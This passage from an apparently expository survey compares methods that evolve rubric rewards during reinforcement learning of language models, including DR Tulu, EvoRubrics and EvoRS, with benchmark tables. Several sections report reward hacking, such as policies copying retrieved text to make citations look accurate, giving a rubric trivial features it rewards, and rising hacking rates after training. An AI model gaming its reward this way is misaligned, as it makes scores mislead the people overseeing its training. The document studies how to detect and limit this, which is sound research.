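Most of those 2 points may not depend on tracking the policy as it changes. For the fourth row, o3-mini wrote criteria after seeing one answer at a time from the original model, which doesn't change, so a developer could have collected them before training. The policy trained with these criteria came within 0.3 points of the full method on the general rubrics and 0.6 on the expert ones. The full method had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, at 56.5 to 51.1.

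The table also compares human and generated rubrics for the same prompts. The human rubrics did better by about 2 points on both sets of test rubrics. People had written the test rubrics under the same guidelines, which may have favored the human rubrics, and the advantage disappeared on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length. Still, this comparison is better evidence for human authorship than the gains in either earlier experiment with human-written material.

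Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum that includes some criteria missing from the rubric, with weights w_I. Then the error in the policy's gradient is at most:

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × ‖w_I‖₁

The first factor measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters, and the second is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a correct criterion reduces the second factor. But the result assumes that the added criteria belong to the true reward, and a wrong one would add its own error.

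An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. They suggest that a good rubric would also reward the useful remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded the remark would train the policy to make a false claim that the original rubric didn't reward.

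### Rubrics that evolve during research

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses less human input. It trains a research agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, the researchers run a search for each question and give the results to GPT-4.1, which writes an initial set of criteria that is used throughout training. For some prompts, the initial criteria come from *Rubrics as Rewards* instead.

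At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the sampled reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It writes positive criteria for useful information the policy has found, and negative ones for bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The program then scores the reports and deletes any evolving criterion on which all reports score the same. Of the remaining evolving criteria, it keeps a fixed number with the highest standard deviation in scores.

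This ranking favours criteria that about half the reports meet. In a group of 16, if half the reports meet a formatting criterion, its standard deviation is 0.50. If only one report gives dangerous advice, the criterion against it has a standard deviation of 0.24, so when the list is full, it is removed before the formatting one. The deletion rule can also remove a criterion that has worked. Once no report copies text, the criterion against copying no longer distinguishes between reports. GPT-4.1 may write it again if copying returns, and criteria from the initial set aren't subject to removal.

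The finished 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks of research tasks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. In a shorter experiment, training without the evolving criteria lowered the score by up to 2 points compared with using both initial and evolving criteria, though the gap was still growing when training stopped. So most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from changing the rubrics.

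Searching before writing the initial rubric also helped. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the policy averaged 56.7 when the rubric writer had search results and 55.6 when it didn't. A single general rubric for all prompts gave 54.8, about the same as before training (54.7).

A strong rubric writer wasn't essential. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT-4.1 and the judge with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from, the average still rose by 4.4 points over 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 for the GPT models. But GPT-5 had written the examples for the earlier fine-tuning, so the agent's training still relied partly on a stronger model.

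### Training the rubric writer with the policy

In the methods so far, the rubric writer itself doesn't learn. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train it alongside the policy, unlike Rubric-ARM, whose writer learns from preference labels. The policy and the writer are the same base model with two separate sets of added parameters. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the writer several rubrics for the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer on every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score, and both models then learn through GRPO. The writer's reward is the average of four parts:

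- discrimination, the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives the answers
- diversity, the difference in meaning between its criteria
- alignment, the judge's rating of how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric for the prompt
- constructiveness, how much the answers improve under the physicians' rubric when the policy revises them with the generated one

People therefore still have an important role. The physicians' rubrics from HealthBench determine two of the writer's four rewards, although they don't score the policy's answers directly. Ding and colleagues also tested a version without the physicians' rubrics, which drops the alignment reward and uses the generated rubric to measure constructiveness.

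They trained on 4,000 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 harder ones. RaR-Medicine is the medical set from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and FollowBench tests whether answers follow instructions.

| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, hard prompts | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | 8.0 | 38.7 | 23.7 |
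| Co-evolution with the physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Co-evolution without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Using the physicians' rubrics to guide the writer worked better than using them as the reward. With Qwen3-8B, the advantage on HealthBench was smaller, at 42.3 to 38.3. Some of the advantage remained when Ding and colleagues froze the writer by removing all four of its rewards. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.1 to 34.5 across that test and others that removed only some of the rewards. Continuing to train the writer therefore added at least 2 points, but even a frozen writer did better than the fixed rubrics. The policy may have benefited from several rubrics for each prompt instead of one.

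The poor result for Online Rubrics Elicitation conflicts with what Rezaei and colleagues found. With Qwen3-8B, the method scored about the same as the fixed rubrics (37.7 and 38.3). Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and were testing a competitor's method, so a score as low as 8.0 may be due more to a failed run than to a flaw in the idea.

### Changing the scoring as well

A new criterion may have little effect if the scoring method stays the same. For example, a judge that gives one overall score may note that a story contains invented statistics and still rate it highly. A separate penalty would be harder to outweigh. *EvoRS* therefore lets a model revise the whole reward system: the criteria, the rules for combining results, and the way of scoring each criterion, which can be a continuous score, a checklist, a penalty or a comparison between answers.

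Every five training steps, a designer model reads recent answers and their detailed scores, diagnoses the main weakness and proposes several changes. The program then applies the old and new systems to the same answers. It adopts a change only if the change fixes the problem, preserves the rewards for sound answers and keeps useful differences within each group.

In the table, the writing score comes from WritingBench and the roleplay score from CoSER, both averaged over three judges. The hacking rates are percentages.

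| Qwen3-4B | Writing | Roleplay | Hacking, writing | Hacking, roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Fixed prompt-specific rubrics | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| Evolving rubrics from *DR Tulu* | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Full *EvoRS* | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Allowing only the criteria to change lowered the roleplay score from 65.7 to 61.2. In the most relevant test, the researchers started a new run with the final reward system from the earlier training and kept it fixed. This run scored 60.6 on roleplay, slightly below the untrained model, but 56.3 on writing, only 0.7 below the full method.

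The roleplay result is the best evidence that the order of changes matters, since the final system already included everything the designer had learned. But that system had been adapted to a policy late in training. It may have been too strict for one just starting, or aimed at faults the new policy didn't yet have, so its failure doesn't show that every fixed rubric would fail.

### Whether the standard drifts

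The main objection is that rubrics rewritten by models may move away from what people wanted, or become easier to satisfy. The training score can't show whether this has happened. If the rubric changes every few steps, a score of 0.7 in week two doesn't mean the same as 0.7 in week one, so a rising score could come from a better policy or an easier rubric. To tell which, a developer needs a separate standard that stays fixed.

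| Method | What limits the changes | Fixed standard used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues | Only the weights change | The original rubric with its human weights |
| Rezaei and colleagues | The human criteria always remain | Human-written rubrics for other prompts |
| Shao and colleagues | The initial criteria always remain | Four benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics |
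| Ding and colleagues | Two rewards depend on physicians' rubrics | HealthBench's hard prompts |
| *EvoRS* | Replay on recent answers | Two benchmarks and a list of faults hidden from the designer |

None of these tests directly measures how far the rubrics moved, but the closest is the version of EvoRubrics without the physicians' rubrics. Its policy did almost as well as the full version's on HealthBench, but fell well below the original model on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench, where the full version improved. Ding and colleagues also found that the rubric writer had drifted towards safety, which its medical training data emphasised. On *RubricBench*, its rubrics picked the better answer in 53.8% of the safety pairs, up from 28.8% before training. The drift helped there, but nobody had asked for it. Overall accuracy was close to guessing with or without the physicians' rubrics (51.9% and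 51.0%).

Training on the physicians' fixed rubrics hurt performance on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench about as much as unguided co-evolution did. So in this one experiment, the physicians' work protected the policy better when it guided changes to the rubrics than when it served as a fixed rubric.

The worry about easier rubrics is partly right. A rubric writer that is rewarded for separating answers can't gain much from a criterion that every answer meets, but it can gain from a trivial one. If half the answers have a heading called "Summary", a criterion that requires the heading separates them perfectly. If the generated rubric also measures constructiveness, the criterion earns a second reward, because the policy can easily add the heading to the other half. The physicians' rubrics would give no credit for adding it.

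Even rubrics revised to target new faults can fail to stop them. *EvoRS* compared the evolving rubrics from *DR Tulu* with fixed prompt-specific rubrics. The evolving rubrics led to less reward hacking in writing but more in roleplay, and in both domains there was more reward hacking after training than before. However, *EvoRS* proposes a rival method, and Shao and colleagues didn't design the *DR Tulu* rubrics for either domain.

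According to its published algorithm, Online Rubrics Elicitation limits drift by discarding the added criteria after each step and starting again from the human rubric. A bad criterion can mislead the policy for one step, but later criteria don't build on it. Another option is to restrict what the rewriting model may change. *MetaRubric* (2026) does this for the multiple-choice questions it uses to check whether an answer supplies certain facts. A model may reword a question, but it must keep the tested facts and the meaning of the correct answer. It can't see answers from the models under evaluation, and it must report failure if no faithful revision is possible. Similar rules could apply to criteria, but a rewriter that can't see the policy's answers can't notice the policy's new faults.

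People could also approve the changes, if there aren't too many. Rezaei and colleagues went through 3,364 training prompts three times, which required about 10,000 revisions and 80,000 new criteria. Checking the revisions at one minute each would take 168 hours, and each training step would have to wait for its reviewers. *EvoRS* considers one change to a shared reward system every five steps, so an expert could read each proposal before it took effect.
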